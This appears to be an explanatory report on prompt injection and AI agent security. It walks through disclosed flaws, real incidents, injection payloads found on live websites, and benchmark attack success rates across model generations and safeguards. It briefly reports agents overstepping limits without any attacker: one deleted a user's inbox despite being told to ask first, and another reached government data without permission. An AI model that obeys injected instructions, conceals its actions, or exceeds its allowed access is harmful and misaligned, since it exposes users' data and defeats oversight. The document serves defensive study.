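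The brief doesn't require any of these practices and sets no minimum standard, deadline or penalty. It often describes a practice as something "some developers" do, and readers can't tell how many members follow each one or how well. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that many agent security problems have no standard test. Without standard tests, customers can't easily compare the security of products, which can create a lemons market.

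The brief also divides responsibility among model developers, companies that offer agents to customers, toolmakers, the websites agents visit, and users. This is sensible because each controls a different part of the system. But the plan relies on users to understand which permissions are risky, and the Forum admits that people may click through warnings without reading them. The Forum has even less influence over the thousands of toolmakers who are not members. A malicious tool is especially dangerous because it can both run harmful code and put instructions into the text that the model reads.

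Some developers deal with this by guiding users to a directory of tools they have checked, while still allowing users and companies to add others. Apple was much stricter with the iPhone, which ran outside applications only if Apple had approved them. A model maker could copy that rule, but its agent would then work with fewer tools, and competitors could still offer the missing ones through the same protocol.

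## The first AI agents in use

A stranger's text can misdirect an agent because the software around the language model joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and anything the agent has fetched into one sequence of text. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, nothing reliably marks which parts of that sequence are commands and which are material to read.

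### How prompt injection works

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her unread email, and a stranger has sent her a message instructing the agent to forward her password reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. The model receives her request and the stranger's in the same sequence of text. Developers train models to ignore instructions that arrive this way, but training only makes a model less likely to follow them, so a message that fails nine times may work the tenth.

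Willison (2025), a programmer who helped create the Django web framework, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, which has the same cause. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query that protects databases. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection, which in his view harms the user, from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something its maker forbids. He thinks jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor.

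His essay is best known for warning about the same three abilities that concern the Frontier Model Forum: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The third is easy to overlook because an agent can send information without an email account. When it opens a web address or displays an image from an outside server, the server's owner sees the requested address, which can contain stolen text.

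Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but an agent that can delete files or make payments can still do damage without sending anything out.

Meta turned the warning into a rule that an agent may have two of the three abilities on its own but needs a person's approval to use all three. The weak point of this rule is the person giving approval. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid developers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among the usual requests for approval. Anthropic published this to promote an automatic alternative, but the result fits the common observation that people click through warnings.

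Willison thinks the ability to send information out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI did roughly this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts ChatGPT's requests to outside servers. Willison welcomed the setting in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running log of such flaws and fixes, but inferred that ChatGPT lacks robust protection without it. OpenAI's head of security said the setting was "not meant for everyone" because it makes the product less useful.

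### Demonstrations and disclosed flaws, 2023 to 2025

Willison's 2025 essay lists fourteen products or features in which he had seen this kind of data theft demonstrated, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. The others include products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and xAI. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route the data took out of the product, though the model would often still have followed the stranger's instructions.

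As vendors let their products do more, attacks on them could cause more damage. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, researchers presented 14 attacks on assistants that used Google's Gemini model. Second Thoughts reports that the researchers hid instructions in shared documents, emails and calendar invitations, and could make the assistant steal from an inbox, connect the victim's computer to a video call or turn on the heating. Other researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment by writing them in white text on a white background. When they asked Perplexity's browser Comet to summarise the page, it created a temporary password for a test account and gave it to them.

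New products still had the same weakness. In September 2025, a day after Notion released agents for its note-taking software, a researcher showed that a PDF with invisible text could make an agent leak a list of clients. That month, other researchers got customer data out of an agent sold by Salesforce. Salesforce had restricted which sites its pages could load images from, but the domain of one permitted site had expired, and the researchers registered it.

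In November 2025, researchers showed that a web page could make Antigravity, Google's new programming tool, send out a user's cloud credentials. Antigravity's agent could visit only approved sites, but these included one where anybody can set up a page that records incoming requests. Google already listed data theft through prompt injection among the tool's known issues, so it would not pay researchers who reported it. This supports the weak claim that early sellers underinvest in security. Google couldn't have made Gemini immune to prompt injection however much it spent, but it could have removed that site from the approved list before release.

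All of these were tests, but in July 2025 a real attacker slipped instructions to wipe users' files into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's programming assistant. Amazon said that the attack had not affected any customer's systems. OWASP (2025) includes Amazon Q among its examples of agents misusing their tools.

### OpenClaw, Moltbook and Cline

OpenClaw is a free assistant that its users run on their own computers. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025, and within two months more than 114,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. It works best with access to its owner's email, calendar, files and chat applications, and it acts without waiting for a request (Krebs on Security, 2026). An owner who sets it up this way gives it all three abilities in Willison's warning.

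In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to ask before acting, but it deleted much of her inbox. Nobody had attacked it. OpenAI's research agents have also gone beyond their orders, including one that reached Australian government data without permission. A security executive quoted in The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) stressed that this "wasn't a criminal attack". Security lag concerns only attacks by outsiders. Strict permissions limit the damage from these attacks and from an agent's own errors, but a model could follow its owner's orders perfectly and still mistake a stranger's message for one of them.

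OpenClaw gave outsiders several ways in. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, found hundreds of its control panels open to the internet because their owners had set them up badly. Anyone who found one could read the agent's passwords and access keys, along with months of private messages. They could also message the owner's contacts as the owner, or change what the owner saw. O'Reilly was describing possible attacks, and his search found only a small share of OpenClaw's users exposed in this way.

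Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, appeared in January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had an OpenClaw agent build it and said he had not written any of the code. Within a week the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents, many of which could presumably read their owners' files. Agents read each other's posts there, so one post with hidden instructions could reach many of them.

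The security company Wiz soon found that the site's database was open to anyone, a more conventional problem. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million keys to agents' accounts. The data also showed that only about 17,000 people were behind the agents, so far fewer people were at risk than the number of registrations suggested.

An attack on users of Cline, a programming agent, reached many real victims. Cline's developers had set up Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and Claude read its title. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed one whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Thousands of systems installed the update, which also installed OpenClaw with full access to the machine.

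Users who trusted Cline's developers lost control over what ran on their computers because the developers had trusted a title written by a stranger, although the unwanted program was a general assistant and not a tool built for theft. The prompt injection was only the first step in the attack. It mattered because Claude worked close to the system that produced Cline's updates, so the attacker could reach people who had never used Claude to sort anything.

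### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Dozens of tools for building agents depend on it. In March 2026 its developers were checking their code with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. The attackers used it to steal the developers' credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

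On 24 March, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*, the malware looked for cloud passwords, server keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and could spread to other machines. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says outside researchers discovered it only because a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until their system crashed.

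Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, while Help Net Security, summarising a report from OWASP, says three hours. Integrity360 says the discovery came 69 minutes after the first upload, which is hard to reconcile with LiteLLM's figure. LiteLLM's developers would prefer to report a shorter time, but they worked directly with PyPI to remove the packages.

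Help Net Security counts nearly 47,000 downloads. The number of victims could be much lower, because many companies' systems download packages automatically each time they build a program. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions, which an outside firm also checked.

The sources also disagree about the attacker. Help Net Security describes an autonomous bot that needed no human direction after its launch, but VPNCentral and Integrity360 blame a group called TeamPCP. According to Integrity360's timeline, the attackers flooded the public warning with spam and used stolen accounts to close it. That looks like people reacting to events, though a bot could have carried out other parts of the attack.

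The attack on LiteLLM did not involve prompt injection, and it would have worked on any popular package whose developers used the compromised scanner. But agents need credentials for the models and services they use, so the computers that run them are valuable targets. One shared package also exposed products from many companies, a danger that critics of software monocultures had warned about.

### A leak in Claude's web tool

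Researchers kept finding flaws in major vendors' products in 2026. In July, Ayush Paul showed that a website could learn private facts about a person using Claude. Ordinary Claude chats contain such facts because the model can use memories of earlier conversations.

Anthropic had anticipated the danger. Claude's web tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that a malicious page couldn't make Claude leak a secret by putting it into a new address and visiting it. The tool's code enforced these restrictions, so they did not depend on the model's judgement. The design had impressed Willison.

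But the tool would also open links on a page it had already fetched. A website's owner chooses its links, and can learn something from which ones a visitor follows. Paul's test site used this to obtain the user's name, home city and employer. It showed its instructions only to Claude, so a person who opened the same page would not have seen them.

Anthropic said it had already found the flaw and did not pay Paul a reward. It removed the exception, so the tool can no longer follow links on the pages it fetches. The fix prevents the leak even if the model follows a malicious page's instructions, but it makes Claude less useful for browsing. There were no known victims.

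Two other disclosed flaws were in the safeguards around a model, and a better model would not have prevented either. Cursor, a programming agent, ran certain harmless commands without asking its user, and an attacker could change the agent's environment so that those commands did something else. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which started built-in tasks when the user clicked. It didn't check that a person had clicked, so another extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's email.

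### Malicious text on live websites

By early 2026, attackers were placing instructions for agents on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports on searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google scanned successive snapshots of a large public web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and suspected people were sharing tools.

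Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten of the payloads Forcepoint found, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. These findings show that people are trying to attack agents this way, but not how many agents read the text or obeyed it.

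There is also some evidence of a market for prompt injection tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw criminals advertising subscriptions to such tools on closed forums. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) puts the price at about $150 a month. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone bought them, and some may be scams aimed at other criminals.

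In October 2026 the company Forever Security said it had caught an attack on a customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* explains that programming agents look for a file with a specific name and treat its contents as instructions from their owner. An attacker had put such a file in the customer's Downloads folder, probably through a compromised website. The file contained instructions to install malware and send out the data that kept the customer logged in to other services. Forever Security said it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage, and later reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

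All of these companies, including Google, sell security products or services, and most of their findings have not been independently confirmed. Still, several companies found similar things by different methods, so marketing is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

### What the published counts measure

OWASP, the association behind the ranking of web risks, also tracks the security of AI agents. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, from June 2026, covers 53 projects on GitHub, 28 of them programming agents. It counts security advisories, the notices in which a project's developers disclose a flaw. Five projects had the most:

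| Project | What it is | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Tool for automating work between applications | 57 |
| Claude Code | Programming agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | General framework for agents | 15 |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Programming agent | 11 |

This table does not rank projects from least to most secure. VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, which dates the data to April 2026, says the number of advisories seems to depend partly on how widely people use a project and how active its community is. Counts of flaws in Windows had the same problem. An advisory also doesn't show whether an attacker ever used the flaw.

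Seven of the 53 projects released a new version at least once a day, and one averaged a release every eight hours, which leaves little time to examine the new code.

Ox Security, which sells tools for checking software, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm and PyPI, two public libraries of ordinary packages, and from collections of agent skills and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Skills are instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a task, while MCP servers offer agents tools. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions, and 16% ran code during installation. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions, none ran code during installation, and 44% told the agent to send data out.

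These percentages cover only the flagged components. If, hypothetically, Ox had flagged 100 servers out of 10,000, 22% would mean 22 servers, or about one in 450 of all servers. So the study is better evidence of how malicious tools work than of how common they are. It suggests that a scanner that looks only for harmful code will miss many malicious skills, since the attack may be written in plain English.

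Ox also reported that 67% of the protocol servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where customers can't check what code is running or notice when it changes. In an earlier case of a harmful change, the first fifteen versions of the tool postmark-mcp were clean, but the next contained a line of code that sent users' data to somebody else.

Automated scans can also report flaws that don't exist. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent examined 19,000 protocol servers and reported 17,558 flaws. A second agent removed obvious mistakes, which left just over 15,000. A third agent checked a random sample of 2,287 and accepted only 438, or 19%. If that rate held for the rest, fewer than 3,000 flaws would remain before any human review. Trend Micro deserves some credit for publishing the third agent's results, since it sells security products and would gain from a higher count.

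### Adoption and readiness

In a 2026 survey by Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browser and 20% to their financial accounts, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Access to email alone can give an agent all three abilities in Willison's warning.

Companies seem poorly prepared, although most of the figures come from organisations with something to sell. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes its own security standard for agents. According to the briefing, 80% of organisations surveyed had seen risky behaviour by agents, such as getting into systems without permission, and only 21% of executives could fully see what their agents could access or were doing.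 IBM, which sells security services, found that 37% of organisations had a policy for detecting AI tools that staff use without approval.

The 80% includes agents that caused trouble without any attacker. "Complete visibility" is a demanding standard that many companies would fail to meet for their human staff. These surveys asked different people about different things, so subtracting one figure from another doesn't give the gap between adoption and readiness.

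It isn't known how much it would help companies to prepare better. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory that contributed to the briefing, said no large, long-term study had compared incident rates at companies with specific technical controls with those at companies with only general policies. He co-founded a company that sells AI security, so he had little reason to play down the evidence.

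### Whether agents had a honeymoon period

If the honeymoon period is the time between a product's release and its first published flaw, AI agents hardly had one. The first published flaw in Notion's agent came a day after release. Researchers already knew about prompt injection, so they could try it on each new product as soon as it came out, whereas attackers of older software often had to study a program first.

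Criminals took longer to exploit the agents. In late summer 2025, Newman still saw an "attack-free grace period". He seems to have missed the attempt on Amazon's assistant, though it apparently did no harm. At about the same time, a security manager at Google said that real attacks were "exceedingly rare".

The end of this quieter period can reasonably be dated to the Cline attack in January 2026. The period lasted almost three years counting from the first ChatGPT plugins, or one year counting from Operator, which could use a browser by itself. Since the attack, people have hidden payment instructions on live websites, advertised injection tools for sale and tried to take over at least one customer's programming agent.

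The documented harm is still small. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, and no confirmed theft on that scale has appeared since. A year later, in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, head of the security company Bugcrowd, still described hacked agents mainly as a future problem. When OWASP updated its list of risks to AI applications in August 2026, security specialists again ranked prompt injection first. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

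OWASP says fewer successful prompt injection attacks reach the public record because companies work hard to stop them. That may be true of some companies, but the record would look the same if few criminals had tried. OWASP also depends on specialists who work on this problem, and OWASP (2026) announced additional industry sponsors soon after the list came out. Its quarterly lists of incidents can't show which explanation is right, because OWASP describes them as selections, and OWASP (2025) said its list mixed real attacks with researchers' findings.

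A better reason to suspect an undercount is that a hijacked agent uses its owner's accounts and permissions. O'Reilly pointed out that data stolen through an agent's normal connections looks like normal traffic. A company might see that somebody had copied its files without learning that a sentence in an email had caused the theft.

Criminals also have easier ways to make money. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker looked for weak passwords and moved on when a target was well defended. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* reports a wave of attacks in the autumn in which criminals used AI agents as tools against people. One victim woke to about 50 emails billing him a total of $449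 for AI services he had not bought.

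## How often attacks succeed against successive AI models

Few attacks on agents are publicly documented, so tests are the best evidence of whether newer models are harder to hijack. Testers measure the attack success rate, or the share of attacks that succeed, but this rate depends heavily on what they count. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and exactly one works in each, the success rate is 1% if testers count attempts and 100% if they count scenarios.

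### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has run two large competitions that offered the public prize money for making AI agents misbehave. The first ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

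The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and rules the agent had to follow. In one, the agent had to keep a user from seeing another patient's medical records. Participants could attack directly, by typing to the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in data the agent would read. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model repeatedly engaged in every forbidden behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

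Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a standard test called ART and ran it on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. Models failed on 20 to 60% of the forbidden behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. Models released later showed only limited progress.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, whose results came out in March 2026. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. All the attacks were indirect, and in nearly all scenarios attackers also had to get the agent to hide what it had done. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attack succeeded only if the assistant did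 both and the summary gave the user no hint of it.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios in the final results, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

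Anthropic proposed this competition, and its model came first. But the website gave the models random names, so participants couldn't go easy on one company's models, and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

Under the rules, participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A criminal who plants text on a web page usually has neither advantage. However, participants could not adapt their attack over several exchanges with the agent, which a patient criminal might be able to do.

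### Why the competitions don't form a trend

Two comparisons of the competitions' success rates give conflicting results, and neither is valid. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4% for the first competition and 3.2% for the second, which would suggest that models hardly improved. Comparing the first competition's 27.1% for indirect attacks with the second's 3.2% would suggest that models became about eight times as hard to hijack.

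The first competition's 27.1% is a share of sessions, which seem to have included several attempts on average, while the second competition counted single attempts. The first also counted any broken rule as a success, while the second usually required the agent to take a harmful action and then conceal it. The two competitions also used different models and scenarios.

Running the same attacks on an older and a newer model is more informative. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

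This comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because participants wrote some of the attacks against it. But the collection contained at most nine attacks per model in each scenario, so at most 369 were written against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on it again, the other attacks must have succeeded against it at least 36% of the time. Google's newer model was therefore clearly better at resisting these attacks, though new attacks written against it might have succeeded more than 16% of the time.

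Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models resistant to attacks, and how a company trains its models appears to matter more. In the second competition, models with higher scores on a difficult science test had somewhat lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

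### Attacks that work on several companies' models

The variety of models on the market gives only weak protection, because many attacks work on more than one company's models. Participants had found 44 attacks in the collection that beat Opus 4.5, the hardest target. On each of the other models, between 44% and 81% of these attacks also worked in the reruns. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, worked on Opus 4.5.

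An attacker who can beat the most resistant model therefore has a good chance of beating the others. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025, and also found that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

Some attacks needed hardly any changes to work in other scenarios and against other models. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. They think such attacks exploit something common to the way companies train models to follow instructions. Critics of software monocultures warned of this kind of shared weakness, but here it extends across competing vendors' models.

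The overlap may look larger than it is, because participants could see an attack work on one model and then adapt it for others, though criminals could do the same.

### Gray Swan's test of successive models

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety test results. The widest comparison of recent models is in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It uses a test of 1,130 indirect attacks in 28 new scenarios, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. The testers took the attacks from another competition, choosing ones that worked on several models.

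| Model | Company | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.2% against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models improved a good deal between the two versions, while OpenAI's leading model stayed almost the same.

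The release date of a company's best model can be a misleading guide to security. Terra and Luna are newer than GPT-5.5 but less capable than Sol, and attacks succeeded against them more often than against GPT-5.5. Moving an agent from GPT-5.5 to Luna would have about doubled the risk on this test.

Anthropic published this comparison itself and had helped develop the competitions behind the test. It ran its own models without extra safeguards (filters and action blocks placed around a model), but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included them. That difference could only have favoured the competitors, so it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

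### Anthropic's results by generation

Anthropic has also tested its models as programming agents, browsing agents, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. It changed these tests several times. The table below draws on Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 (2025), Opus 4.6 (2026), and Opus 5. All the models could reason at length before acting, and none had extra safeguards.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
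|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version, 200 attempts per scenario | Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 70.0% |
| Coding, earlier version | Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Coding, earlier version | Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding, July 2026, 200 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 57.5% |
| Coding, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 32.5% |
| Computer use, first attacker, 200 attempts | Sonnet 4.5 | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Computer use, first attacker | Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
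| Computer use, stronger attacker, 200 attempts | Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, July 2026, 200 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50.0% |
| Computer use, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7.1% |
| Browser, 389 scenarios, 10 attempts | Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% | 54.2% |
| Browser, 389 scenarios | Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | 18.8% |
| Browser, 389 scenarios | Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 2.1% |
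| Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55.0% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 7.0% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 8.5% |

Within each test, the newer Opus model did at least as well as the older one, and usually much better. The large differences between tests probably have little to do with the models. Attackers succeeded in 0.29% of attempts against Opus 4.6 in one browser test and in 31.5% against Opus 4.8 in the next. The later test used only attacks that the agent was sure to see, many of them written by professionals. But neither test included both models, so Opus 4.8 could also have been less secure than Opus 4.6.

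The browser test with 129 scenarios gives one clear case of a newer model doing worse. Attacks on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale, succeeded in 5.9% of attempts, according to VentureBeat's report on the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. The rate for the later Mythos 5 was 29.7%, about five times as high. Opus 4.8's rate was 31.5% on both occasions, which suggests that the scenarios stayed the same. If they did, Mythos 5 was less secure than Mythos Preview on this test.

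Extended reasoning didn't always help either. On the ART test, attackers who had 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 14.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 21.7% with it. Anthropic could investigate this only to a limited extent because Gray Swan had kept the scenarios secret. Anthropic did not see the same effect in its other tests of the model.

### What safeguards add

Adding safeguards has sometimes reduced successful attacks more than switching to a newer model. In late 2025 Anthropic tested several models in its browser extension. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates fell to 2.0% and 1.4%. Attacks therefore succeeded a quarter as often against the older model with these safeguards as against the newer one without them.

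Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards is Auto Mode. One part checks whatever the agent receives for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. In the test with 129 browser scenarios, Auto Mode cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.08% against Opus 4.8, and from 3.70% to zero against Opus 5.

Safeguards have been less effective for agents that operate a whole computer. In July 2026, a filter on incoming data reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight out of 14. That rise was probably chance, but with so few scenarios it is hard to tell whether the filter helped much.

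A stricter filter can also disrupt legitimate use. The safeguards Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.6 raised false alarms 15 times less often in real use than the previous ones. In tests of that model, they let attackers succeed in three of 389 scenarios, compared with one under the older safeguards. The difference is too small to prove that security suffered, but a company may prefer a filter with fewer false alarms to the one with the lowest attack success rate.

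These results also mean that two products with the same model can differ greatly in security. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs with at least some safeguards. Another company may build an agent around the same model without any, and the higher attack success rates would then be more relevant to its customers.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

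1 − (1 − p)^n

On Gray Swan's test, a single attack attempt against Opus 5 had a 0.2% success rate. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, but the measured figure was 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the single-attempt rate was 3.1%, which would give 37.6% after 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in the ART test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. These figures appear to combine direct and indirect attacks, because Anthropic later reported 16.5% after 100 attempts for indirect attacks alone. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38.2% after ten attempts and 99.2% after 100, so the gap between the expected and reported rates grows with more attempts.

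The formula overestimates because attempts aren't independent. A model may be vulnerable in one scenario and very resistant in another, so a failed attempt is a sign that the next one in the same scenario will probably fail too. Suppose a model is safe in 97 of 100 scenarios, and in the other three each attempt has a 1 in 15 chance of succeeding. The average success rate per attempt is 0.2%, the same as Opus 5's. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker has a 64.5% chance of succeeding at least once in each of the three weak scenarios, which averages to only 1.9% across all 100.

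The same idea fits the Opus 4.5 results surprisingly well. If the model was safe in 37% of cases, and each attempt in the rest had a 7.5% chance of succeeding, the success rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Real cases surely don't divide so neatly into two groups, but the fit suggests that the attacks were reaching a limit by 100 attempts, and that another hundred from the same collection would have added little.

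That limit applies to a fixed collection of attacks. In the second competition, where people could write new attacks, successes kept rising steadily. An attacker with new ideas may succeed in a scenario where repeating old attacks a thousand times would fail.

### What 0.2% means over a million attempts

A million attempts with an average success rate of 0.2% will produce about 2,000 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the successes may be very unevenly spread. In the example with three weak scenarios, all 2,000 would come from those three, and users in the other 97 would be safe.

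A criminal would also reuse attacks that work instead of choosing them at random, and he can put the same text on many websites or in many emails. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude or GPT model each had originally beaten, at least half worked again. So even if the average success rate over a thousand different attacks is 0.2%, the best of them may work half the time against the right target.

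However, the attacks in Gray Swan's test had already worked on several models, and many malicious instructions on real websites are much cruder. Safeguards would also stop some attempts. So 2,000 successes per million isn't a forecast for Opus 5's users, but it shows that even a rate that looks negligible can produce many victims.

More attacks can also cancel out a lower success rate. The rate fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5, so the number of successes would stay the same if attackers made two and a half times as many attempts. The number of malicious instructions that Google counted in its web archive grew by 32% in three months. If attempts grew at that pace, they would reach that level in about ten months.

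### Why a score of zero doesn't last

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning in its computer-use test. Three months later, it used a stronger automated attacker from Gray Swan, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Blocking a list of known attacks is easier than stopping real attackers, who can see that an attempt has failed and change it.

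OpenAI has built such an attacker for its own use, a model called GPT-Red, which it trained by letting it attack other models while they learned to resist, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). In a copy of the second competition, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios it had not trained on, while human participants had succeeded in a small share of them. It also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, lowering the price of one product to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Competitions between people can therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do, although few criminals could afford the computing power that OpenAI used.

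Auto Mode's perfect score in the browser is good evidence that the success rate is low against these attacks, but it can't establish that the rate is zero. Even if attackers could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would find no successes about 5% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result a big deal but noted that it depends on both safeguards being on.

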